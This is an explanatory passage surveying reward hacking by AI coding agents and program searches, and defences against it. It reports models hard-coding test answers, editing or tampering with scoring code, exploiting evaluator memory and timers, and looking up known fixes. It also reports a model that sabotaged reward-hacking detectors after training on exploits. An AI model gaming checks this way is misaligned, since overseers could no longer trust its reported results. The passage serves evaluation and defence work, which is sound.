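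Zhao and colleagues measured the gap at every step of the search and found that it didn't go away, as it would be expected to if agents wrote fragile programs first and improved them later. The average gap over the middle half of the runs rose late in the search under AIDE and Linear and stayed roughly flat under Autoresearch. The worst gaps often grew.

The study of self-improving agents reports a much sharper trend on KernelBench, where the gap between public and private success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. The paper suggests that the early steps produce most of the real gains and that later ones increasingly exploit the public measure.

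The figures are also consistent with a simpler explanation. Suppose two thirds of all public gains fail to carry over, however late they come. If 40% of tasks show a public gain by step 10 and 87% do by step 100, the difference grows from 27 to 58 points, even though each public gain is as likely to carry over as before. Telling the two explanations apart would require the share of public gains that fail at each step, but the paper reports failures only as a share of all tasks.

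In three example runs traced by Gallego, the visible and held-out scores behaved similarly until a single accepted edit introduced code tuned to the visible settings. That edit made the held-out result fall below that of the starting program or become incorrect, while the visible score kept rising. Longer search makes such an edit more likely, but it can happen early. Opus 4.7 added its special case to the proof-checking routine in the fourth round.

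By contrast, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that the rate of reward hacking on kernel tasks fell over successive agents. Its search repeatedly rewrote the harness, the software that surrounds a language model and organises its work, and selected new agents by a numerical grade that didn't measure reward hacking. The paper measured reward hacking afterwards, using the same comparison between isolated and full use. It acknowledges that its results don't identify which rewrites were responsible for the fall.

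These findings are compatible because the searches selected different things. In the other studies, searching longer meant choosing more programs by the same score they could exploit. Here it meant choosing agents by their grades on other kinds of task, without using the kernel scores. An agent that got its grades by exploiting quirks of those tasks would have had no particular advantage on kernels, whereas better general working habits could carry over.

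## Programs that exploit how the scoring is run

GenProg produced the 304 patches that passed despite giving wrong outputs on its own tests, largely because the scoring scripts didn't check the outputs. Some scripts checked only whether the program finished without reporting an error, so a patch could pass by making the program stop early and report success. Adding tests, even held-out ones, would not have helped, because the scripts would not have checked those outputs either.

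### Leftover answers and slow baselines

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary search in which language models write GPU kernels. Sakana claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a library for neural networks. Users who tried the kernels soon found that some didn't work as claimed, and one measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

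Exploits of this kind depend on how computers reuse memory. An evaluator may run the reference program first to get the right answer, then release the memory that holds it. Releasing the memory doesn't erase its contents. When the candidate kernel allocates memory for its output, it can receive the same block, which still contains the right answer. A kernel that does no work then looks both correct and extremely fast, so a search that selects for speed will favour it.

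*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined a whole benchmark for measurement faults. Seven language models wrote kernels for KernelBench's problems, making five attempts at each, and the fastest correct attempt counted. GPT-5.5's kernels ran on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch under the standard scoring, but 0.88 times as fast under corrected scoring, where none of the other models did better.

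Most of the drop comes from correcting the baseline. Recent Nvidia processors have special circuits for multiplying matrices, but PyTorch uses them for ordinary 32-bit numbers only if the user changes one setting, which the standard benchmark doesn't do. A kernel that uses these circuits therefore appears much faster than PyTorch, although any user could get the same speed by changing the setting. On problems that chain several operations together, correcting the baseline lowered GPT-5.5's score from 1.67 to 0.88, and stricter tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. A kernel that benefits from the slow baseline may still be correct and fast, so it hasn't necessarily gamed the benchmark.

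The stricter tests revealed clearer cases. One problem is to implement ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The standard test inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so the correct output is always the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged if the array had exactly the dimensions used in the test, and ran a real ReLU otherwise. The evaluator recorded a 374-fold speed-up, but the kernel failed when the inputs were negated.

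This kernel resembles candidate B more than Sakana's exploit, because it fits the test inputs and doesn't tamper with the evaluator. On 14% of the problems, at least one model's kernel passed the standard tests and failed the new ones, but that figure includes ordinary bugs, such as formulas that lose precision for large numbers. Zhang and colleagues varied the arrays' values but kept their dimensions fixed, because they regard tuning code to known dimensions as normal practice. Gallego counted such tuning as a failure whenever the gain didn't carry over to another size.

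### Verifiers that forgive small errors

Searches can game the scoring of mathematical problems, even though a computer can check a proposed solution directly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a 2025 paper on applying AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, describes searches that found loopholes in the checking code instead of solutions.

A program can exploit a condition that must hold at infinitely many points when the verifier checks only some of them. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at those points and −1 halfway between them. A cosine with a higher frequency can pass a finer grid in the same way. People rarely write such a function by accident, but a search will move towards one if negative values raise the score.

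Rounding is another source. Computers store most numbers to about 16 digits, so a verifier has to forgive tiny errors, and a careless one forgives larger errors than it needs to. AlphaEvolve's record for packing 26 circles of different sizes into a unit square raised the sum of their radii from 2.634 to 2.635. If a verifier accepted overlaps of up to 0.001, a search could enlarge every radius by 0.0005 and gain 0.013, which is thirteen times the real improvement, without finding a better arrangement. (The tolerance here is invented for illustration.)

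### Scoring code that the candidate can edit

In ordinary software work, the tests are in the same folder as the program, so a coding agent with permission to change the program can often change the tests too.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks: assessing credit risk, classifying small photographs, and deciding whether film reviews were positive. The agents could edit every file in their workspace, including the code that calculated their score. Their instructions were to improve the score, with no mention of tampering.

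In half of the runs, the agent altered the code that computed or reported the score. No agent read the held-out data during training, although the workspace also allowed that. Calculating the result with a clean copy of the scoring code outside the workspace stopped tampering from affecting it.

The rate of one half may not mean much. Two agent designs each made half of the runs, and the rate was 0.5 with each language model, as it would be if one design always edited the scoring code and the other never did. The models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, are small and old. Any edit to the scoring file counted as an attempt to tamper, so some of these attempts may have been clumsy editing, although the altered scores tended to be too high.

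In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured tampering more precisely by using the Countdown puzzle, where answers are easy to check. The model can rewrite both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test. Training rewards it when the test passes. A separate check, which the model never sees, compares its answer with the original puzzle. A run counts as cheating if it passes the test but fails the separate check.

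Of eight models trained with GRPO to pass the test, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle, so training doesn't always lead a model to exploit an open loophole. One of the two, Qwen2.5-3B, ended up cheating on about 60% of puzzles, always by changing the target to a number it could reach.

### Answers that the candidate can look up

In SWE-bench Pro, a model tries to fix a bug or add a feature in a real software project, and the benchmark runs tests on the result. Each task comes from a change the project's developers already made, so a solution exists, often on a public website. According to OpenAI, leading models went from passing 23.3% of the 731 public tasks to 80.3% in eight months.

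Some of those passes came from finding the developers' solution. Jain used a language model to audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting (*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an undated post from the coding-tool company Cursor). In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web, instead of working it out. In 9% of all runs, it searched the project's version history, which still contained changes made after the bug.

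Jain then removed the history and blocked most of the internet. Pass rates fell from 87.1% to 73.0% for Opus 4.8 and from 74.7% to 54.0% for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5.

Retrieved fixes account for 63% of the 87.1% score, or about 55 points, but blocking them lowered the score by only 14 points. Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. If losing web access also hampered honest work, the true share is higher.

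Look-ups can still distort comparisons between models. Jain gives these pass rates for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark:

| Model | Open access | History and web restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the score rises by nearly 15 points with open access but by only 6 with restrictions. Cursor has an interest in this finding because it promotes its own private benchmark as less vulnerable. But in its audit on SWE-bench Pro, its own model's score dropped the most. The size of the gaps also depends on the prompt, since models looked up answers more often when told to keep working without stopping.

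The company Poolside had the same problem during training. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a reinforcement learning run whose SWE-bench Pro score rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, with no similar rise on other benchmarks. The model had been reading the version history. After they removed it, agents looked for the project on GitHub, and after they blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives and package registries. The Center for AI Safety also hides the history and blocks GitHub in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which notes that the official copies of the tasks may still lack these protections. Two published scores on this benchmark may therefore measure different things.

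Look-ups were much rarer in another developer's audit, which used *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a set of tasks for an agent at a computer's command line. Unlike SWE-bench Pro's tasks, these don't come directly from changes to public projects, so ready-made solutions are harder to find. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that a model judge flagged 24 of 500 passes (4.8%) as reward hacking, all on 10 of the 89 tasks. In some of the flagged passes, the agent read the expected answer in a set-up file, and in others it downloaded the benchmark's own solution.

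It isn't always clear what counts as a look-up. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists searching for a bug's exact title or error message as a behaviour that can lead to hacking, but programmers do this every day. On an image-rendering task, one agent that Adams and colleagues examined found a well-known program for a similar problem and took ideas from it without copying it. The researchers declined to call this cheating because relating a new problem to a solved one is a normal part of engineering.

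### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided such judgements by making honest passes impossible. It took tasks from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, and used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the written task. The "one-off" version makes a single expected answer wrong, so if the task implies that f(2) is 4, the test requires 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the right test and adds the wrong one, so f(2) has to be both 4 and 5.

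Zhong and colleagues instructed the models to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. Any pass therefore breaks the instructions. For the SWE-bench tasks, they also confirmed that neither the original solution nor an unchanged program passed.

GPT-5, one of eight models tested, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which are short, self-contained problems. Claude models mostly edited the tests on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as counting how often the test had called a function and giving a different answer the second time, or returning an object that compares as equal to anything.

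Small changes to the set-up had large effects. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate was 92% with loose instructions and 1% with the strictest. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, strict wording only lowered it from 66% to 54%. Adding a formal way to flag a faulty task and end the run lowered it further, to 9%. Without this option, the model had to submit another attempt after each failure, even though its instructions were to stop. The option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

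These rates come from tasks the model couldn't complete honestly. Such tasks are unusual, so the rates don't predict how often it cheats in ordinary work. The same model mostly stopped cheating when it had an alternative to cheating, so it wasn't simply failing to understand the task.

### One model, three published figures

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of the tasks. The horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures, about 71 hours when it left them out, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

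The range is so wide because the horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to success rates crosses 50%. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever tasks become four times as long. If it completes 55% of eight-hour tasks, its horizon is 12 hours. If it completes 75%, its horizon is 72 hours, and at 85% it is 257 hours. A dispute over how to score three in ten of the longest runs could therefore produce a range like METR's.

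METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so only the lowest figure is in the range it can measure well. But that figure may be too low, because GPT-5.6 Sol may have been able to do some of the tasks on which it cheated. Similarly, Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved most of the tasks whose answers it looked up.

### When a capable model writes the candidates

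Random search can find faults in an evaluator too. Zhong and colleagues cite a 1998 paper in which an evolutionary search for a way to land aircraft got a perfect score in a simulator. It applied a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator recorded it as zero. The search had no information about overflow, so it could find the fault only by chance, and it would have missed a fault that no series of small edits leads to.

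A capable language model can read the scoring code, recognise a benchmark, and recall how other evaluators have failed, which is the situation that adversarial Goodhart describes. In one run that Jain audited, an agent couldn't reproduce a reported bug because the installed software already included the fix. It inferred that someone had solved the problem and went looking for the solution. Random edits involve no such reasoning, and the number of candidates matters less with a model because it may find the exploit on its first attempt.

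Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would pass the tests without solving the problem. He ran each passing patch alongside the correct one to confirm that they behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%. Both models faced the same tests, so an evaluator that resists gaming by one model may not resist gaming by its successor.

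Rajan's models were told to cheat, so his figures measure their ability to cheat, not their inclination. Inclination doesn't always increase with ability. In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

#### Whether intent matters

It is hard to reserve the word "gaming" for deliberate acts when a model wrote the program, because its intent can be unclear. Zhang and colleagues call the ReLU shortcut deliberate because the code checks for the exact dimensions of the test. The check shows that the code was fitted to the test, but GPT-5.5's prompt included the test inputs and asked for speed, so the model may have treated those inputs as the only ones the code had to handle. Adams and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own agents, which nobody had told that looking up a solution was cheating.

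The definition of gaming leaves out intent because even a blind search can game a score. Khalifa and colleagues point out that reward hacking requires only a loophole, not a hidden agenda, so it can arise in an otherwise well-behaved model. Leaving out intent also lets researchers measure gaming, because they can compare a score with a trusted check but can't observe a motive.

Intent, or something like it, affects which remedy will work. If a model misunderstood what its user wanted, clearer instructions should help. When Adams and colleagues added a sentence forbidding copied solutions, their agent cheated less but didn't stop. The remaining cases are harder to explain as misunderstanding, though a model can also be bad at following instructions.

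### What training on a gamed score does to a model

A search over program text that finds an exploit produces a bad program, whereas reinforcement learning that finds one makes the model more likely to use it again, including on tasks where nothing is wrong with the evaluator.

Such exploits are common in training material. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that 60 of its developers' training environments showed the model some form of the reference answer. In one collection of coding tasks, agents fetched material from the internet in 11 of the 19 runs that earned full marks. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-32B was trained on tasks whose version history still contained later changes. The model tended to earn its rewards by reading those changes.

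A model can start cheating after training on only a small number of examples that cheat. Khalifa and colleagues took the models that had not exploited the loophole in Countdown-Code and, before applying GRPO, fine-tuned them on 15,599 puzzle solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did unprompted when it couldn't find an answer. After the same GRPO training as before, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96.3% of puzzles, always by tampering with the test, but Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero.

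For Qwen2.5-7B, the cheating clearly came from bad examples in the fine-tuning data. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero throughout GRPO, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles legitimately, more than under any other treatment they tried. Keeping only solutions that pass the test is a common way to clean training data, but it can't remove the ones that pass by cheating.

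Real training data may contain more errors of this kind. Rajan checked 873 of the runs used to train an open coding model, all of which had passed their tests. A language model reviewed the evidence and judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. Many were probably mistakes rather than attempts to game the tests, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 1.2%.

The habit also spread to other programming tasks. A language model judged whether HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests did so by copying the expected answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of passing solutions judged to have copied rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. Copying answers differs from rewriting a test, so the model seems to have learned something more general than one exploit. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) later used Countdown-Code in a different training study and also found that rewarding only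 the test result quickly taught a model to exploit the test.

#### Misconduct beyond code

In November 2025 Anthropic researchers reported a much broader effect in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They taught a model about several exploits, either through documents written for the purpose or through its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Claude's real training that they knew were exploitable. As the model learned to use the exploits, it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about hiding its aims, and in 12% of trials tried to sabotage code meant to detect reward hacking.

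When the researchers told the model during training that using the exploits was acceptable, it still learned to use them, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. One interpretation is that learning the exploits leads to wider misbehaviour when the model learns them as a form of rule-breaking, and that giving permission prevents this.

In an August 2026 attempt to replicate the finding, training on an exploitable score still led to reward hacking, but not to egregious misalignment. Anthropic's set-up was unusual in using its own model, documents that taught the exploits in advance, and tasks from its own production training. Anyone without access to that model and those tasks has to use substitutes. Since a change in the training prompt was enough to remove most of the effect, a different model or a different way of introducing the exploits could plausibly do the same.

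*Countdown-Code* doesn't settle the disagreement, because Khalifa and colleagues looked only for gaming in other programming tasks, not for sabotage or deception. Its models also learned from another model's solutions, a few of which cheated, while Anthropic's model learned about exploits from explicit descriptions. Evidence from more than one set-up therefore suggests that gaming spreads from one coding task to another, but broader misconduct seems to depend on particular conditions that nobody has yet identified.

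## Building the score and judging a result

The studies in the last two sections could count gamed programs because they compared the score with a check the search did not use. Anyone running a search can plan such a check in advance. The steps below follow the order of the work.

### Writing down the goal

Before choosing tests, it helps to write down what the program is for, which inputs it will receive, and the conditions it will run in. For the threshold program, one sentence is enough: return 1 for every whole number from 7 upwards and 0 for every smaller one, whatever number a user enters. The last clause already rules out candidate B, the table of ten answers. For a GPU kernel, the description should state whether the kernel will run on one array size or many, since that determines whether tuning it to the visible sizes is an achievement or a fault.

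Tests that disagree with the written goal encourage gaming. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested coding agents on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and found nine whose tests contradicted the task or rejected valid answers. One of the nine asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but its test accepts only one arbitrary pair. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine problems and on one of the other 145. If gaming clusters on a few tasks, their tests are the first thing to check.

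### Held-out tests that differ in kind

The visible tests should cover every requirement, including features that the search should not need to change. On GSO, a benchmark about speeding up real software, a Gemini model made a library faster by deleting the code that lets users save certain objects. The tests passed because none of them involved saving one.

The simplest way to get held-out tests is to set some of the existing ones aside at random. Gabor and colleagues did this with 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and found that it added little. Across three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven gamed the tests, three used a shortcut that couldn't solve the problem in general, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three other programs with shortcuts passed both sets.

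Randomly splitting a test suite can't expose a shortcut that works on every test in it. Claude Code answered one problem by trying every arrangement for inputs up to 3 and printing 0 for anything larger, with a comment that most large test cases probably had the answer 0. If that guess is right for every large case in the original suite, the program passes both halves of any split. There was also little gaming to find, since none of the three agents hard-coded answers on more than about 2% of the problems with sound tests.

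Held-out tests expose more failures when they break an assumption that a shortcut depends on. SpecBench's tests combine features that the visible tests check separately, Gallego's use a new problem size, and negating the inputs exposed the kernel that returned its inputs unchanged. Some of the extra failures will be genuine mistakes rather than gaming, as some were in SpecBench.

One way to design these tests is to list what the visible tests have in common and change one feature at a time. The ten threshold tests all use positive numbers no greater than 10, so held-out tests could include negative numbers, numbers just above 10, and very large numbers. Running a deliberately fake program, such as candidate B, on the held-out tests shows whether they can detect fakes. If it passes, they are too similar to the visible tests.

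### Random inputs, properties and proofs

A trusted reference program makes it easy to generate more tests. In differential testing, a tester runs the reference and the candidate on the same random inputs and looks for differences in their outputs. The reference can be slow as long as it is correct. *Frontier-Eng* checks fast encryption and hashing code against OpenSSL this way.

Random inputs quickly expose common faults but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000. Candidate B is wrong on every number above 10, so it almost certainly fails on the first input. Candidate A with t = 8.5 is wrong only on 7 and 8, and 300 random inputs have a 0.06% chance of including either. Testing the numbers just below and just above the boundary would catch the fault.

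Another GSO task involved checking whether a list of row numbers was consecutive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a check that looked only at the first, middle and last entries. It accepts the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 as consecutive, so the code returns row 3 instead of row 7. The tests didn't reveal this because they used random lists, which rarely match a consecutive list in all three positions. A better test generator would start with a consecutive list and change one entry.

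When there is no reference program, a tester can use property-based testing, which checks properties that every correct output must have. The threshold program's output should never fall as its input rises, and candidate B breaks this rule between 10 and 11. One property is rarely enough. Gabor and colleagues describe a case where GenProg had to repair a sorting program and the checker tested only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list. The checker also needed to confirm that the output contained the same items as the input.

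Differential testing fails silently if the reference and the candidate share a mistake, or if the candidate calls the reference. Checking properties separately can catch a shared mistake, and keeping the reference where the candidate can't run it prevents such calls. For short programs, a proof of equivalence like STOKE's covers all inputs.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs in real use, and a tester draws n inputs at random from that use. The program passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence:

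p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 inputs and no failures, p is below about 1%. Getting below 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs, and below one in a million takes about three million. These figures apply only to the kind of input tested. If users enter numbers near 7 far more often than the generator does, they will encounter the faults of candidate A with t = 8.5 more often than the tests did.

The calculation also assumes that the tester chose the program before seeing its results. A program that fails 1% of the time passes 300 random inputs with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If a search produces 50 such programs with unrelated faults, the chance that at least one passes everything is

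1 − (1 − 0.049)⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

A tester who reports only the program that passed would then claim, with apparent 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below 1%.

One correction is to test each candidate on more inputs. To keep the chance that any of the 50 wrongly passes below 5%, each may have at most a 0.1% chance, which takes about 690 inputs instead of 300. A million candidates would need only about 1,670, because the number of inputs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. This correction works only if the candidates don't depend on the test results. The other correction is to run the surviving program on 300 new inputs. A program with a 1% failure rate would again pass only 4.9% of the time.

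### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

*Frontier-Eng* makes its evaluators and reference data read-only and runs each candidate in a temporary folder that contains only the files it may use. It takes the score from the evaluator's log, so a candidate can't report its own score. Some tasks also use several random seeds or random inputs to make memorised answers less useful. For coding tasks taken from public projects, the version history and the developers' published fix also need to be hidden, since they can reveal the answer.

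Making an evaluator's files read-only doesn't protect it if it runs in the same process as the candidate. KernelBench measures time with an ordinary Python function, and a candidate can replace that function in memory with one that always returns zero. The file on disk stays the same, but the reported speed-up becomes infinite. Running the candidate in a separate process and timing it from outside prevents this.

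The reference program needs protection too, because the speed-up is its running time divided by the candidate's, so slowing it down raises the score. In one attack on KernelBench, a language model found the reference program in memory and made it do useless multiplications before each timed run. The evaluator reported a speed-up of 93,862. Any result faster than the hardware could physically manage is a sign that the evaluator has failed. A simple check before the search is to submit a program that does nothing and another that stops immediately, and confirm that neither gets credit.

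### Attacking the evaluator before the search does

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) describe the attack on the reference program in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, whose lead author also led *ImpossibleBench*. They asked three leading models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without doing the work, and the models succeeded on 323 (16%). In a task that required setting up a virtual display in three resolutions, a model replaced the command that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines.

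They used three language-model agents in a loop to repair such evaluators. A hacker tries to pass without solving the task, a fixer changes the evaluator to block the successful exploit, and a solver attempts the task honestly to check that a real solution still passes. If the solver fails, the loop discards the change. The hacker can read the evaluator's code, and fixes found on one task are available to other tasks that share its scoring code.

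The loop used Gemini 3 Flash for the attacks and repairs. The results below come from tests with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Measure | KernelBench before | KernelBench after | Terminal-Bench before | Terminal-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks using published exploits that succeed | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints that succeed | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts that pass | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

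KernelBench's tasks share one evaluator, so a single repair protects them all. Terminal-Bench's 77 tasks each have their own tests, and better tests can't protect some of the tasks. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, which leaves the same visible result as ordinary deletion. The repaired evaluators also rejected honest work more often. For example, a new check on a task about debugging a statistical model blocked faked results but rejected some legitimate changes to the method.

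The KernelBench result is less complete than it appears in the table. To save time, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver agent with a fixed reference solution. The fixer then blocked a standard PyTorch function for loading custom kernels, which the reference didn't use but most honest solutions did. The loop's final evaluator therefore rejected every honest attempt. The 98% was measured after a later repair removed the excessive restrictions. An evaluator that rejects everything also has a 0% attack rate, so neither figure means much without the other.

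They also created the KernelBench attacks once and ran the same programs against every version of the evaluator, so the zero shows that old attacks stopped working. Only attacks with a reported speed-up of at least 12 counted, so smaller inflation could have gone unnoticed. The loop's own hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds. Anyone using this method should expect to repeat it when a stronger model becomes available, and should stop a repair if legitimate programs begin to fail.

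### Consulting held-out tests more than once

A held-out set loses its value if its results influence the search, even when nobody sees the individual tests. Suppose the set has 100 yes-or-no questions, and a search submits 100 sets of random answers and receives only the total score for each. It keeps the sets that got at least half right and takes a majority vote on each question. On average, the sets it keeps match the right answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The resulting answers score about 70% on the held-out questions but would still score about 50% on any others.

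*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes this attack on the public rankings of machine-learning competitions. With k submissions and n questions, the false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n). Choosing when to stop a search, or which settings to use next, also leaks information, though usually far less efficiently.

#### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces Thresholdout, a procedure designed to reveal as little as possible about the held-out data. It compares a candidate's average score on the visible data with its average on the held-out data. If the difference is below a threshold with random noise added, it returns the visible score, which reveals only that the two scores roughly agree. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with noise added and uses up one unit of a fixed budget. It stops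 returning scores when the budget runs out.

If the threshold is 0.04 and we ignore the noise, the answer for a program with a visible score of 0.95 and a held-out score of 0.94 is 0.95. Candidate B has a visible score of 1.0. If its held-out score is 0.6, the answer is about 0.6 and the budget falls by one.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, if the tests are independent random draws from real use. But the number of overfitted candidates it can report grows at most with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes this limitation, which matters for program search, where overfitted candidates are common.

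The guarantee also requires a lot of data. For 1,000 candidates, a budget of ten, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula in the main theorem gives about 17 million held-out tests. Someone with a reference program could generate that many, but they could avoid the problem just as easily by generating fresh tests for each candidate. With a few hundred handwritten tests, Thresholdout is a sensible way to limit how much information the held-out tests leak, but the guarantee doesn't apply.

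#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, solves an easier problem, which is estimating how good the best candidate is so far. It reveals a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. It also rounds each new score it reveals to the nearest multiple of the margin. With a margin of 0.05 and a best score of 0.80, a candidate that scores 0.83 is reported as 0.80, and one that scores 0.86 is reported as 0.85. At this margin, the displayed score can rise only about 20 times between 0 and 1, which limits how much information a search can get from it.

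The Ladder's error grows with the cube root of log(k)/n, so extra submissions add much less error than on an ordinary ranking. For 1,000 candidates and the same error and confidence as before, its bound requires about 70,000 tests. Running several searches at once requires more tests if each search has its own record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so 20 separate searches need about 20 times as many. Keeping one record of the best score across all the searches avoids most of this increase.

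These are worst-case bounds, and ordinary reuse can be much less harmful. Blum and Hardt re-examined a competition in which 200 teams made nearly 1,800 usable submissions, scored on 3,600 public examples. They found little overfitting, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original method. They reason that people who only check whether a new entry clearly beats their last one already do roughly what the Ladder does. An automated search that uses every small change in a score is closer to the voting attack.

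### Watching the two scores

Logging the visible and held-out scores together shows when a search has begun to exploit its tests, but if the held-out score is used to decide when to stop, it is no longer fully held out. It is therefore best to split the held-out tests into one set for monitoring the search, preferably through the Ladder or Thresholdout, and another that is left untouched until the end.

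A small gap between the visible and held-out pass rates means little. If each set has 200 independent tests and the pass rates are near 90%, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points, so chance alone often produces a 3-point gap but rarely a 10-point one. If the held-out tests differ in kind from the visible ones, they are often harder from the start, and whether the gap widens is then more informative than how large it is. In the runs that Gallego traced, a single edit raised the visible score and ruined the held-out one. Saving every version lets you return to the program as it was before such an edit.

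Stopping too late is the obvious failure, but one unlucky measurement can also make a search stop too early. Repeating the measurement on new monitoring tests before ending the run is a small effort compared with the harm of stopping too early.

### Reading the winning program

Someone should read the program the search selects, since most of the exploits in earlier sections are easy to recognise in the code. Typical signs are long tables of constants, conditions that match the exact sizes in the tests, files opened for no clear reason, and missing features. If an agent wrote the program, the record of how it did so can be just as useful for spotting exploits. The program isn't ready to use until someone can explain why it is so fast or so accurate.

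#### Language-model judges

Reading every candidate takes too long, so some projects ask a language model to do it. Gabor and colleagues gave model judges the problem and the finished program, but not the tests. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 caught every known case of gaming and wrongly flagged one honest program. On the nine faulty problems, it missed two cases of gaming and wrongly flagged two honest programs.

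The perfect detection rate is based on only about four gamed programs. By the formula for clean results, the true miss rate could still be as high as 53% after zero misses in four attempts. Reviewers also mainly checked programs that at least one detector had flagged, so they would probably have missed a case that fooled every detector. The problems were also short contest problems, and *ImpossibleBench* found that judges were substantially less accurate on the larger programs in SWE-bench.

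False alarms become a problem when gaming is rare. Gabor and colleagues cite a review by METR that found gaming in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs. METR's judge missed 16.7% of the gamed runs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the honest ones. That makes 15 correct flags and about 35 false ones, so a flag should lead to a closer look rather than automatic rejection.

HackDetector, the judge used for GSO, gets more information: the relevant tests, an expert's solution, the model's solution and a set of written criteria. GPT-5 judges each case several times, and the majority vote decides. On average, HackDetector classed 30% of the models' attempts as gaming, and 18% of attempts were exploits that passed the correctness tests. Among attempts that also reached 95% of the expert's speed-up, which GSO requires for success, between 1% and 5% were gaming. Removing these gaming attempts moved OpenAI's o3 from second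 place to sixth.

GSO tuned the judge by checking hundreds of cases the judge had flagged. This helps reduce false alarms but can't reveal the cases it misses. Voting helps with random mistakes. If a judge is wrong 20% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of five votes is wrong about 6% of the time. But if a misleading comment in the code fools the judge every time, all five votes will be wrong.

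Some searches ask the model to review its own work for gaming, which gave mixed results in the study of self-improving agents.

#### Cheaper detectors

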